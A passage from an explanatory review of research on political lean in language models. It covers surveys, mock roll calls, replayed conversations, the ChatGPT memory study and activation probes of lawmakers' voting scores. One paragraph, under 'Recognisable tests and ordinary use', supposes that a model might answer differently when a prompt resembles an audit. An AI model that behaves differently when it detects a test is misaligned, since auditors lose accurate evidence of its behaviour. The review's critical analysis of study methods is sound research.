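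The mock votes are probably weaker evidence than the questionnaires. Aldahoul and colleagues note that a bill's description rarely makes its ideological direction obvious. The models had only that description, while a real legislator also knows who sponsored the bill and what the party leaders want. The researchers measured how consistently each legislator voted with the majority of their own party, and how consistently each model sided with one party's majority over the other's. The typical legislator's result corresponds to voting with their party about 95% of the time. The typical model's corresponds to siding with one party about 79% of the time on bills and 55% on court cases. A scaling method places anyone with such a mixed record towards the middle, whether the votes reflect moderate views or guesses.

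At least one extreme position also looks like an artefact, reflecting the order of the answer options more than the bills. The votes of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, placed it among the most liberal members of Congress. But when the researchers shuffled the order of "yea", "nay" and "abstain", its votes agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

W-NOMINATE also gave the models a second coordinate, which the researchers interpret as civil rights and social justice. They conclude that the models are more liberal on it than most Democrats. However, they also describe the upper end of this axis as conservative and place most models above the Republicans, so the result is hard to interpret.

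### Do strong positions offset each other?

The study's main claim is that models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out. For example, Mistral Large's survey answers were liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. A single average would hide this difference, and a user who asked only about policing would get conservative answers.

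But offsetting is less common in the survey than the claim suggests. Across all combinations of model and topic, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models were furthest left on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. Most fell between those two averages on gun control, immigration and taxes.

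The researchers also measured how mixed each set of answers was. They scored every conservative answer as 1 and every liberal answer as −1 and took the variance:

variance = 1 − (average score)²

Variance is 0 for someone who always gives the liberal answer and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter had a variance of 0.79, a split of about 73 to 27. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82 to 18, close to the 0.61 of strong partisans. So in the survey, most models resemble committed Democrats who sometimes give a conservative answer. The idea that models hold extreme views on both sides that balance out fits the mock votes better, though some of that balance may come from guessing.

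### From survey answers to conversations

People rarely ask chatbots to answer polls, so Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the lean carries over to ordinary use. They took the opening questions from 1,019 political conversations that Americans had held with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and sent them to five newer models. Three AI judges labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral, and the majority label counted.

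| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Every model leaned left on balance, but most answers were neutral. Grok had nearly the smallest gap between liberal and conservative answers, yet it was one of the least neutral models. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice, and these leanings offset each other more clearly than in most of the survey results.

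The persuasion experiment suggests a similar gap between survey answers and conversation. The researchers chose models with unusually liberal or conservative survey answers, but the models moved opinions only when told to argue a side. Unsteered conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for steered ones. The unsteered models may have failed to persuade because they showed little of their survey lean in natural chat.

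### Why did two tests in 2026 disagree?

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes it as a test of balance on controversial matters. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

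| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave one-sided left-leaning answers twelve times as often as one-sided right-leaning ones.

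A few weeks later, researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden collected about 148,000 texts from six models and reached a different conclusion. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models did not favour any party and that only Grok stood out.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, describe the method. They took 97 propositions from quizzes that match Swedish voters to parties, added ten of their own, and inserted each into 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a speech. Each task had a neutral version, a version calling the proposal a good idea and a version calling it a bad one. An AI rater scored each text from 2 (only arguments for the proposition) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on a proposition is its average score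 on the neutral versions, leaving out refusals. For example, on a third legal gender Grok produced 11 texts scoring 2, one scoring 1, 25 scoring 0, 17 scoring −1 and 20 scoring −2:

(22 + 1 + 0 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46

The parties' positions were −2, −1, 1 or 2. On this issue, Grok was therefore 0.54 from the Liberals (−1) and 2.46 from the Greens (2). On average across the 97 propositions, the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were closest to all six models. But none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

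Much of the disagreement between the two tests comes from how they define a position. The tests used different versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, but their results also differed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both included. It gave one-sided left-leaning answers 70% of the time in the American test and showed no significant party preference in the Swedish one.

The Post coded answers as left or right. Bruinsma and colleagues coded texts as for or against a proposition. Their propositions leaned both left and right, with some for higher taxes and others for lower taxes, so a model that wrote in favour of every proposition would have no overall lean. Some results suggest that this happened. With a neutral prompt, no model produced mostly opposing texts on any proposition. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a liberal proposal, and 0.79 on repealing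 the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this, since the researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

The comparison with parties adds to the problem. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party would be 1 on each issue where the party agreed or disagreed, and 2 where the party completely agreed or disagreed. The closest party would therefore be the one with the mildest answers. The real distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92, so the measure makes it hard to tell agreement with a party from general neutrality. This affects GPT most, since it produced mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions.

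Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar set of writing tasks in the United States, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, so the use of writing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Politics also differs between the two countries. Sweden has eight parties, and its Social Democrats combine centre-left economic policy with a tougher line on crime, so a text that would sound Democratic in the United States may sound ordinary in Sweden.

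Neither test is conclusive on its own. The Post's figures are good evidence that several chatbots give one-sided answers to contested American questions, but the figures depend on which questions the Post chose. The Decoder points out that the right-leaning position on some of those questions conflicts with scientific consensus. The Swedish study gave every model the same prompts, so it is good evidence about how the models differ. It is weak evidence that they are centrist, because a non-significant difference may be a small lean that the test could not detect. The two tests produced similar results for Grok. It gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights in the Post's test, and in the Swedish study it was much more conservative than the other models on gender, migration and crime.

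### Wording, roles and refusals

A model's score would mean little if a small change of wording reversed its answers, so Aldahoul and colleagues changed their survey prompt and compared the new answers with the old ones. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across 33 models, agreement averaged 0.77 when they reworded the instruction to answer as a voter, 0.72 when they removed the voter role, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model. Most of the lean in these models therefore does not come from playing a voter.

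But the researchers left out models that chose a side on fewer than half of the questions under any of the wordings. With those models included, the averages fall to 0.67, 0.62 and 0.53. GLM 5 Turbo, for example, was among the most liberal models in the survey, but its score reflects how it played a voter under one prompt. When the researchers reworded the voter instruction, it gave usable answers to only 19% of the questions, and without the role it gave none.

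*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models on the Political Compass under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the scores shifted with the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model was asked to discuss a proposition before choosing an answer. An average over many prompts is more trustworthy than a single test, although it still depends on which prompts the researchers include.

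Refusals are hard to score because declining to answer is sometimes neutral and sometimes withholds help from one side. Bruinsma and colleagues counted refusals separately and found them in only 0.9% of texts. Writing tasks seem to avoid most of the refusals that direct questions provoke, perhaps because a request for an essay does not ask for the model's own opinion. That also makes a one-sided essay weaker evidence of a default stance than a one-sided answer to a direct question. The models argued against a proposition at least 97% of the time on average when asked to, and argued for one between 83% and 93% of the time.

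### The effect of the user

Most tests start with a blank conversation, but ChatGPT's memory feature lets it use stored information about a user. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University tested whether memory changed its political answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed software that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. Each account received every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) without being told which had used memory.

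The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. To estimate the effect of memory, the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average gap between answers in the same setting. For example, if the answers with memory scored −1 and 0 and both answers without memory scored 0, the average gap across settings would be 0.5. The gaps within settings would be 1 and 0, which also average 0.5, so the estimated effect would be zero. If both answers with memory had scored −1, the estimated effect would be 1.

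Across all the questions, the effect was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. These preliminary estimates are small, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Some answers changed much more, though. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, received an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it. The second answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

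The result fits Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adjust their survey answers when users state their politics. Participants in the Princeton study did not have to state their party, because their earlier conversations could contain clues. A test that starts from a blank conversation measures how a model answers without such clues, which matches an average user's experience only if the adjustments cancel out across users.

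### Can AI raters judge slant?

Most research teams can't read 148,000 essays, so AI models do much of the rating, and their own leanings could affect the results. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Models that rate essays this way would exaggerate a left lean and miss a strong right one.

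In the replayed conversations, Aldahoul and colleagues' three judges agreed only modestly, at 0.38 on the scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and models from all three companies had written some of the answers being rated, although the researchers describe the judges as coming from companies whose models were not under test. The judges did not see which model had written which answer, but a judge could still rate answers in a style like its own more highly. Bruinsma and colleagues used a single rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had prepared 540 texts for two people to check, but the check was not yet finished.

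Human ratings provide some reassurance. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, which matches the Post's later results. The perceived lean varied by subject. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

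This agreement between the parties is hard to attribute to a biased AI rater or to Republicans seeing hostility everywhere. But people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted if the facts favour one side, so their ratings do not show that an answer was unfair.

### Recognisable tests and ordinary use

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Few people besides researchers send a chatbot dozens of survey questions in a fixed format, and a model trained on studies of political bias could associate that format with an audit. The test would then understate the model's lean if its answers were more careful than usual, or overstate it if the model gave answers it associated with academics. Researchers can reduce this risk by using questions from real users, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with the replayed conversations, or by sending questions through real accounts,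 as the Princeton researchers did.

A reasonable reply to many of these objections is that users deal only with a model's outputs. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model's expressed ideology matters only to the extent that it affects users. On this view, a test does not need to uncover a stable attitude behind the answers. If a chatbot gives one-sided answers about healthcare, its users receive them whatever the cause, and a lean that changes with the prompt is a property of the product rather than a measurement error.

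The reply is strongest for tests that resemble ordinary use. It is weak for a mock roll call, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to vote on a bill as a member of the House. Even with realistic questions, researchers can miss part of what users see if they query a model directly, without the instructions, search tools and memory that a company adds to its chatbot. Political questions are also a small part of what people ask. Aldahoul and colleagues classified only 3.5% of 42,300 conversations between Americans and ChatGPT as political.

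The reply also applies only to outputs that someone has tested. If post-training has only hidden a model's preference for one side, an unfamiliar prompt or further training might bring it out.

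## Can a lawmaker's voting score be predicted from a model's activations?

Before looking for a political lean inside a model, a researcher has to find out whether the model represents political positions at all. Members of Congress are a convenient test because DW-NOMINATE already places them on one scale. Kim and colleagues showed that a simple regression on a model's activations can predict these scores when the model is given little more than a lawmaker's name. Later studies repeated the result with other models and another parliament. The predictions are accurate, but party membership alone could account for much of that accuracy, and they describe the lawmakers' positions rather than the model's own lean.

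### How the experiment works

Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt for each member of the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021. There were 552, counting the president, the non-voting delegates and members who arrived mid-term. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied the first words of the reply, such as "In 2019, Bernie Sanders said that". The prompts didn't include the politician's party or state, or name a policy. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the statement.

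In Llama-2-7b-chat, each head's activation was a list of 128 numbers, and the researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the 1,024 heads. Let xᵢ be a head's activation for lawmaker i, and let yᵢ be that lawmaker's score on the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE. Ridge regression finds the weights θ that minimise:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here θ·xᵢ is the weighted sum that serves as the prediction, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose a head produced only one number, 1 for a lawmaker with a score of 0.5 and −1 for a lawmaker with a score of −0.5. Without a penalty, the best weight would be 0.5, which fits both lawmakers exactly. With λ = 1, the setting the researchers chose, the best weight is 1/3. The penalty pulls predictions towards zero, so a pattern gets a large weight only if it holds across many lawmakers.

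To test the probes on lawmakers they had not seen, the researchers used two-fold cross-validation. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, fitted the probes on one half and predicted the scores of the other, then swapped the halves. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the true one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of lawmakers and d is the difference between a lawmaker's predicted and true ranks. If a probe ranks four lawmakers correctly except that it swaps the first two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

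The best head in Llama 2 reached a correlation of 0.854, compared with 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b, two models of about the same size. Many heads in the middle layers scored around 0.8, so the information is spread widely through the network. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation to 0.870 in Llama 2, but averaging 512 heads lowered it to 0.848, because the weaker heads diluted the better ones.

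### Could the result be luck?

Among 1,024 heads, one might predict almost any label by chance. Kim and colleagues checked this by shuffling the scores among the lawmakers and fitting the probes again. The correlation fell to about 0.15. It probably stayed above zero because the best-fitting of so many heads will always fit a little noise.

They also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between −1 and 1. The new labels still depended entirely on the old ones, but the best heads predicted them at only about 0.55. The activations therefore match the liberal–conservative order much better than they match an arbitrary function of the same scores.

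Another check replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can find curved patterns that a linear probe misses. The network scored 0.855 in Llama 2, almost the same as the linear probe. It did slightly better than the linear probe in Vicuna (0.872 against 0.861) and slightly worse in Mistral (0.838 against 0.846). A weighted sum seems to capture nearly all the information that either probe can find.

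### Memorised scores and news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are public and are probably in a model's training data, so the probes might only have been retrieving memorised numbers. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying the same probes, without refitting them, to 400 American news outlets. The prompt asked for a statement from a news source, and the reply began with words such as "Fox News reported that". The researchers compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst rate each article together.

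With the 32 best heads, the correlation was 0.798 in Llama 2 (an appendix to the paper gives 0.765), 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores for the model to memorise, so the direction must reflect something that lawmakers and outlets have in common. That could be a general left–right scale or a simpler association with one of the two parties, since Fox News and Republican politicians often appear together in text.

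The predictions transferred less well to other countries. For 411 political parties outside the United States, their correlation with a standard left–right measure based on party manifestos was 0.531. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries.

The study of senators by Wu and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt that models only repeat memorised scores. The scale they built from ChatGPT's answers matched people's perceptions of how liberal or conservative senators are more closely than DW-NOMINATE did, even within each party. ChatGPT could not have done better than DW-NOMINATE if it were only reciting those scores. Adding DW-NOMINATE to ChatGPT's scale did not significantly improve the match. But this evidence comes from a different model's answers, so it doesn't show what the heads of Llama 2 contain.

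### The European Parliament

In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis, Nourji (2026) applied the same method to the European Parliament of 1999–2004. The labels were left–right scores for 695 members from 15 countries, which political scientists had estimated from the Parliament's roll-call votes using NOMINATE. The prompt differed only in the year and in describing the person as a politician in the European Parliament.

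The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model. The last column comes from a control in which the model only had to reverse the letters of an American politician's name.

| Model | Congress, 2019–21 | Congresses, 1999–2005 | European Parliament, 1999–2004 | Letter reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.415 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
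| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.798–0.813 | 0.458 | 0.692 |

The models also contain information about European politicians, but less of it, or in a form that is harder to extract. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, and that the Parliament's left–right dimension may not line up with the American one. The European data is older, but this is not the main reason, since the probes did almost as well on Congresses from the same years as on the recent one. The European probes also overfitted more. In Qwen, for example, the best head's correlation was 0.169 higher on the members used for fitting than on the others, compared with a gap of 0.019 for Congress.

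For each model, Nourji correlated the heads' scores on Congress with their scores on the European Parliament. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.92, so heads that predict American positions well also tend to predict European ones well. Correlations with the letter-reversal control were only 0.48 to 0.62.

This is limited evidence for a shared political scale. Each parliament had its own probes, so the same head could use one direction for Congress and a different one for Europe. The two political prompts were also worded almost identically, unlike the letter-reversal prompt, and similar wording could make the same heads informative whatever the probes were predicting. Predicting something unpolitical, such as the politicians' ages, from the same prompts would help show whether these heads are informative because of the wording or because of the politics.

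### Reversing the letters of a name

The letter-reversal control was meant to remove politics from the task while keeping the names. The model had to output only the name with its characters reversed, yet probes still predicted the person's voting score at 0.68 to 0.77. The political prompt raised this by 0.08 to 0.20.

So most of the signal does not depend on asking the model to speak as a politician. A familiar name is enough for the model to compute information about the person, some of it connected with their politics. Nourji concludes that the probes partly depend on who the politician is and do not isolate an abstract representation of ideology. The control also weakens the interpretation that the original probe detects a perspective the model has adopted, because the letter-reversal task gave the model no perspective to adopt.

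Even much simpler systems can predict a lawmaker's party far more accurately when given names. *C-QUERI* (2025) trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to identify the party of members of Congress from questions they asked at committee hearings. With the names at the start of each passage left in, BERT was right 92% of the time. Without them, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common party.

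### How much could party membership explain?

A probe that had learned only who is a Democrat and who is a Republican would already do very well. Suppose that every Democrat's score is to the left of every Republican's. If a probe gave all Democrats one number and all Republicans another, its rank correlation with the true scores would be:

ρ = √(3p(1 − p))

where p is one party's share of the members. For parties of equal size this is 0.87, the same as the result for the 32 best heads in Llama 2. The probe would get this score without being able to tell Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez from the most conservative Democrat in the House.

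That comparison puts the real probes at a slight disadvantage, because they give each lawmaker a different number and so have to order the members of a party even with no information about that order. A probe that separated two equally sized parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would score only 0.75. To reach 0.854, its order within each party would have to correlate with the true order at about 0.4. The best heads therefore probably contain some information about differences within the parties, though much less than the headline figure suggests. The letter-reversal results are about what party membership plus noise would produce.

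Kim and colleagues did not report correlations within each party, which would have directly tested whether the predictions reflect more than party membership. Nourji lists analyses that control for party as future work, along with tests on the names of people who are not politicians. The tests on names matter because a name can also suggest someone's sex or ethnicity, which may be related to their position within a party.

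*Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) found that a language model's estimates of Swiss members of parliament's positions correlated at 0.963 with scores based on their votes, but captured differences within some parties less well. The estimates came from the model's outputs, but a probe on its activations could have the same problem.

Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe has learned more than a lawmaker's party. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control in a study of how models reason. Its probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer a question directly, but an activation's position in the reasoning also predicted this well. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and refitted the probes.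 All 50 main probes did better with the real labels, so they had learned more than position. For Congress, a researcher could shuffle DW-NOMINATE scores among Democrats and among Republicans. If a probe fitted to the real scores did no better than one fitted to the shuffled scores, it would have learned only party.

Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, concedes that DW-NOMINATE voting scores are closely tied to party but argues that a narrow explanation is unlikely because the probes work beyond the data they were fitted to. Zhang fitted probes to politicians' names and applied them to images in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and pictures. The probes' readings from 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated with the members' voting scores at 0.54. Zhang concludes that the model combines identity, party, ideology and appearance in one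 shared dimension. That may be right, but Zhang acknowledges that the model could have recognised some of the faces. A shared dimension that mostly separated Democrats from Republicans would also give this kind of result.

Some of the apparent errors within parties may also be errors in the NOMINATE scores used as labels. For example, NOMINATE placed Ocasio-Cortez near the middle of the first-term Democrats in this same Congress because of protest votes. A model that represented her as one of the most left-wing members would be closer to most observers' view, but a probe that recovered this would do worse on the test.

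### Probes on text without names

Researchers can avoid the problem of names by using political text instead, as Tam did with congressional tweets. In the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe for the tweet author's party performed close to chance, but from layer 14 on it separated the parties well. At layer 18, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

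The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from comparing pairs of tweets and the second from classifying each tweet alone. The readings for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets followed bell curves of equal width, the best dividing line would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. That would still give the probe a clear advantage, but the probe had learned from labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples.

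Tam does not say whether tweets by the same member could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the probe might have learned the habits of individual members. For example, Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. A probe trained on one year's tweet could classify another year's correctly without detecting anything conservative about it. Putting all of a member's tweets in either the training data or the test data would prevent this.

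Other studies have used political statements. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found a head in Llama 3.1 8B that identified political leaning with 90% accuracy. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines. A probe for a single left–right axis did well on new statements from the same collection but less well on statements from other sources. Testing on similar text is therefore not enough, because the probe may have learned features of the collection, including GPT-4o's way of writing for each side, as well as politics.

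### Does the probe or the model do the work?

A probe learns from labels, so its success partly depends on what it can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The paper proposes a control task, in which each word receives a random label that it keeps throughout. A probe can do well on this task only by learning an arbitrary list. The researchers then calculate:

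selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity is evidence that a probe's accuracy depends on the representation and not just on the probe's own capacity to learn. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than more flexible probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

By analogy, the best head in Llama 2 has a selectivity of 0.854 − 0.152, or about 0.70. But scrambling lawmakers' scores is an easier check to pass than a control task for words. In the word task, the same words reappear in the test, so a powerful probe can succeed by memorising their labels. The lawmakers in the test half are all new to the probe, so memorising can't help it predict their random scores. The check is good evidence against luck, but it hardly tests how much the probe learned by itself.

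Control tasks have also attracted criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74% on random labels, only 20 percentage points below its result on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study by that measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. If each label depends on the word, an activation that identifies the word contains what a probe needs to predict the label. Likewise, an activation that identifies a politician gives a probe access to anything associated with that politician.

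The letter-reversal task also illustrates the more basic objection, that a model may not use the information a probe finds. The activations contained information about how lawmakers vote, which has no obvious role in spelling a name like Bernie Sanders backwards. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the text changes, as Kim and colleagues also did in steering experiments.

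### Whose position does the probe predict?

The probes show that models encode, at least roughly, who stands where in American politics. All these results concern the positions of other people or texts, so they do not measure the model's own political lean. The correlation of 0.854, for example, measures only how well a probe recovers the order of the lawmakers.

The direction could still be used to measure the political lean of a model's own text, and Kim and colleagues measured activations along it while the models wrote ordinary essays. This use assumes that the direction represents the same thing when a model writes its own text as when it processes a politician's name, which the experiments on lawmakers do not test.

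### Larger models

The main results come from small models. Llama 2, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen 2.5 have about 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, which has 2 billion. Hu and colleagues tested eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and found that left- and right-leaning statements were more clearly separated in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one.

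That trend suggests that political information will be at least as easy to find in larger models, but it covers only a small range of sizes. Factors other than size also matter. Llama 3.1 is barely larger than Llama 2, yet its best head did much better on the European Parliament (0.667 against 0.415). Nourji suggests that broader multilingual training may have helped, although Qwen 2.5 also had such training and reached only 0.458.

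Nourji says models beyond this range are untested, and Tam warns that larger ones may spread the same concept over more layers or represent it in a different form. Developers of the largest commercial models generally don't give outsiders access to activations, so independent researchers can't use this method on most of the chatbots in the questionnaire studies.

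## Where does the model itself fall, and where is the centre?

A probe can rank lawmakers correctly even if its zero doesn't mark the political centre. If the best Llama 2 probe of Kim and colleagues had placed every lawmaker 0.3 too far to the right, its rank correlation would still be 0.854, because the order would be the same. The error wouldn't affect comparisons between lawmakers, but an essay that should score −0.1 would score 0.2, and a liberal lean in the model would look like a conservative one. To measure a default model's lean from its activations, a researcher has to know what score the probe would give a text with no lean.

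In roll-call scaling, researchers set the centre by fixing the positions of legislators such as Ted Kennedy and Jesse Helms. A probe's scale comes from its labels, and that scale may not hold for kinds of text that the researcher didn't use to fit the probe, such as essays or a chatbot's answers.

### Essays that read slightly conservative

Kim and colleagues had their three models write essays on policy issues such as immigration and abortion, without naming a politician. They took a reading from the lawmaker probe after every token. In Mistral's essays, the readings were liberal at "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and conservative at "immigration can cause problems". Across many issues, the three models' essays scored 0.054, 0.048 and 0.143, all slightly right of zero. The researchers say the results may indicate a conservative skew in Mistral.

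Ratings of text from the same models give the opposite result. For a steering experiment, the models wrote 1,134 statements on nine issues, 162 of them without steering. GPT-4o rated the statements from 1 to 7, with lower numbers for more liberal text. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect) with the average rating of ten people, a mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents. For each of the three models, the unsteered statements averaged below the midpoint of 4, on the liberal side.

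The difference in prompts may explain some of the conflict. An essay can describe both sides of an issue, but the researchers began every rated statement with "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that", so the model had to continue with a first-person opinion. The same model could write a balanced essay and a liberal statement of belief, in which case both measurements could be right.

The readings also do not distinguish describing a view from holding it. One passage with a liberal reading was "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits", which a conservative could write before disagreeing with it. In an essay that covers both sides, such passages would tend to offset one another, and the average would be near the reading of the ordinary prose around them.

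Ordinary prose need not read zero. Suppose that 90% of an essay's tokens have no political content and read 0.1, while the other 10% are liberal and read −0.4. The average is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.05

This essay is liberal wherever it is political, but its average reading is slightly conservative and about as large as two of the three reported figures. Those figures may therefore not reflect political content either. To rule this out, a researcher would need the readings of politically neutral prose by the same model.

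### What zero means for a probe

Kim and colleagues give the formula for a predicted score as θ·x, with no constant term (intercept). A score of zero means only that the positive and negative terms of the weighted sum cancel. It does not necessarily match the average lawmaker or the midpoint between the parties.

The difficulty is easier to see if we split each activation into a part m that all prompts of one kind share and a part z that differs between prompts:

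reading = θ·m + θ·z

Across the lawmaker prompts z averages zero, so the average reading is θ·m. The regression has no intercept, so it pushes θ·m towards the lawmakers' average DW-NOMINATE score. Essays have a different shared part, m′, because they are longer, they do not open with a politician's name, and most of their tokens come from the middle of a text. Their average reading therefore shifts by θ·(m′ − m), even if their politics match those of the lawmaker prompts.

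An intercept would not solve this. It would add the same constant to every reading, and the regression would fit that constant to the lawmakers' data, so the readings for the essays would still be off by θ·(m′ − m).

The scale runs from −1 to 1, so a slight shift can change the sign of a reading as small as 0.05. Changes in the readings within an essay are better evidence, because a shift that affects the whole essay cancels out when passages are compared. Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the essay readings to future work, and the averages are not good evidence that any of the three models leans right.

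### A balanced model on the Republican side

*The Neutral Mask* presents a stronger form of the same puzzle. Tam used the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In Tam's collection, Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 along this direction and Republican tweets averaged 0.080. The midpoint is −0.003, so zero is a reasonable centre between the parties for tweets by members of Congress.

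Tam then took readings from the base and instruct versions of the model for 84 unfinished sentences. Some were about contested issues, and others about history ("The Vietnam War was"), science ("Evolution by natural selection is") or everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| Version | Lowest reading | Average | Highest reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 0.101 | 1.253 | 0.235 |
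| Instruct | −0.011 | 0.169 | 0.388 | 0.07 |

The base model's lowest reading came from "The ACLU fights for", about a civil liberties organisation, and its highest from "The Heritage Foundation promotes", about a conservative think tank. It continued both sentences as if the organisation were writing, using "we" for the ACLU. The instruct model introduced each organisation from the outside and listed its positions.

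The Heritage sentence is almost five standard deviations above the base model's average, so the range of 1.75 depends heavily on that one prompt. But the narrowing isn't due to this outlier alone. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the instruct model's.

Some of the narrowing in the instruct readings could come from formatting. An instruct model normally receives a prompt inside a chat template that always ends with the same marker. Activations recorded at that marker would resemble one another whatever the topic. If the instruct readings were taken there, the narrowing would partly reflect the template rather than a change in how the model represents politics.

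The readings cluster more tightly around their own average, which Tam describes as compression towards the centre, but that average moved away from zero, from 0.101 to 0.169. The new average is 0.9 standard deviations to the right of the average Republican tweet. If Republican tweets follow a bell curve, it is further right than about 82% of them. Even the instruct model's lowest reading is well to the right of the average Democratic tweet.

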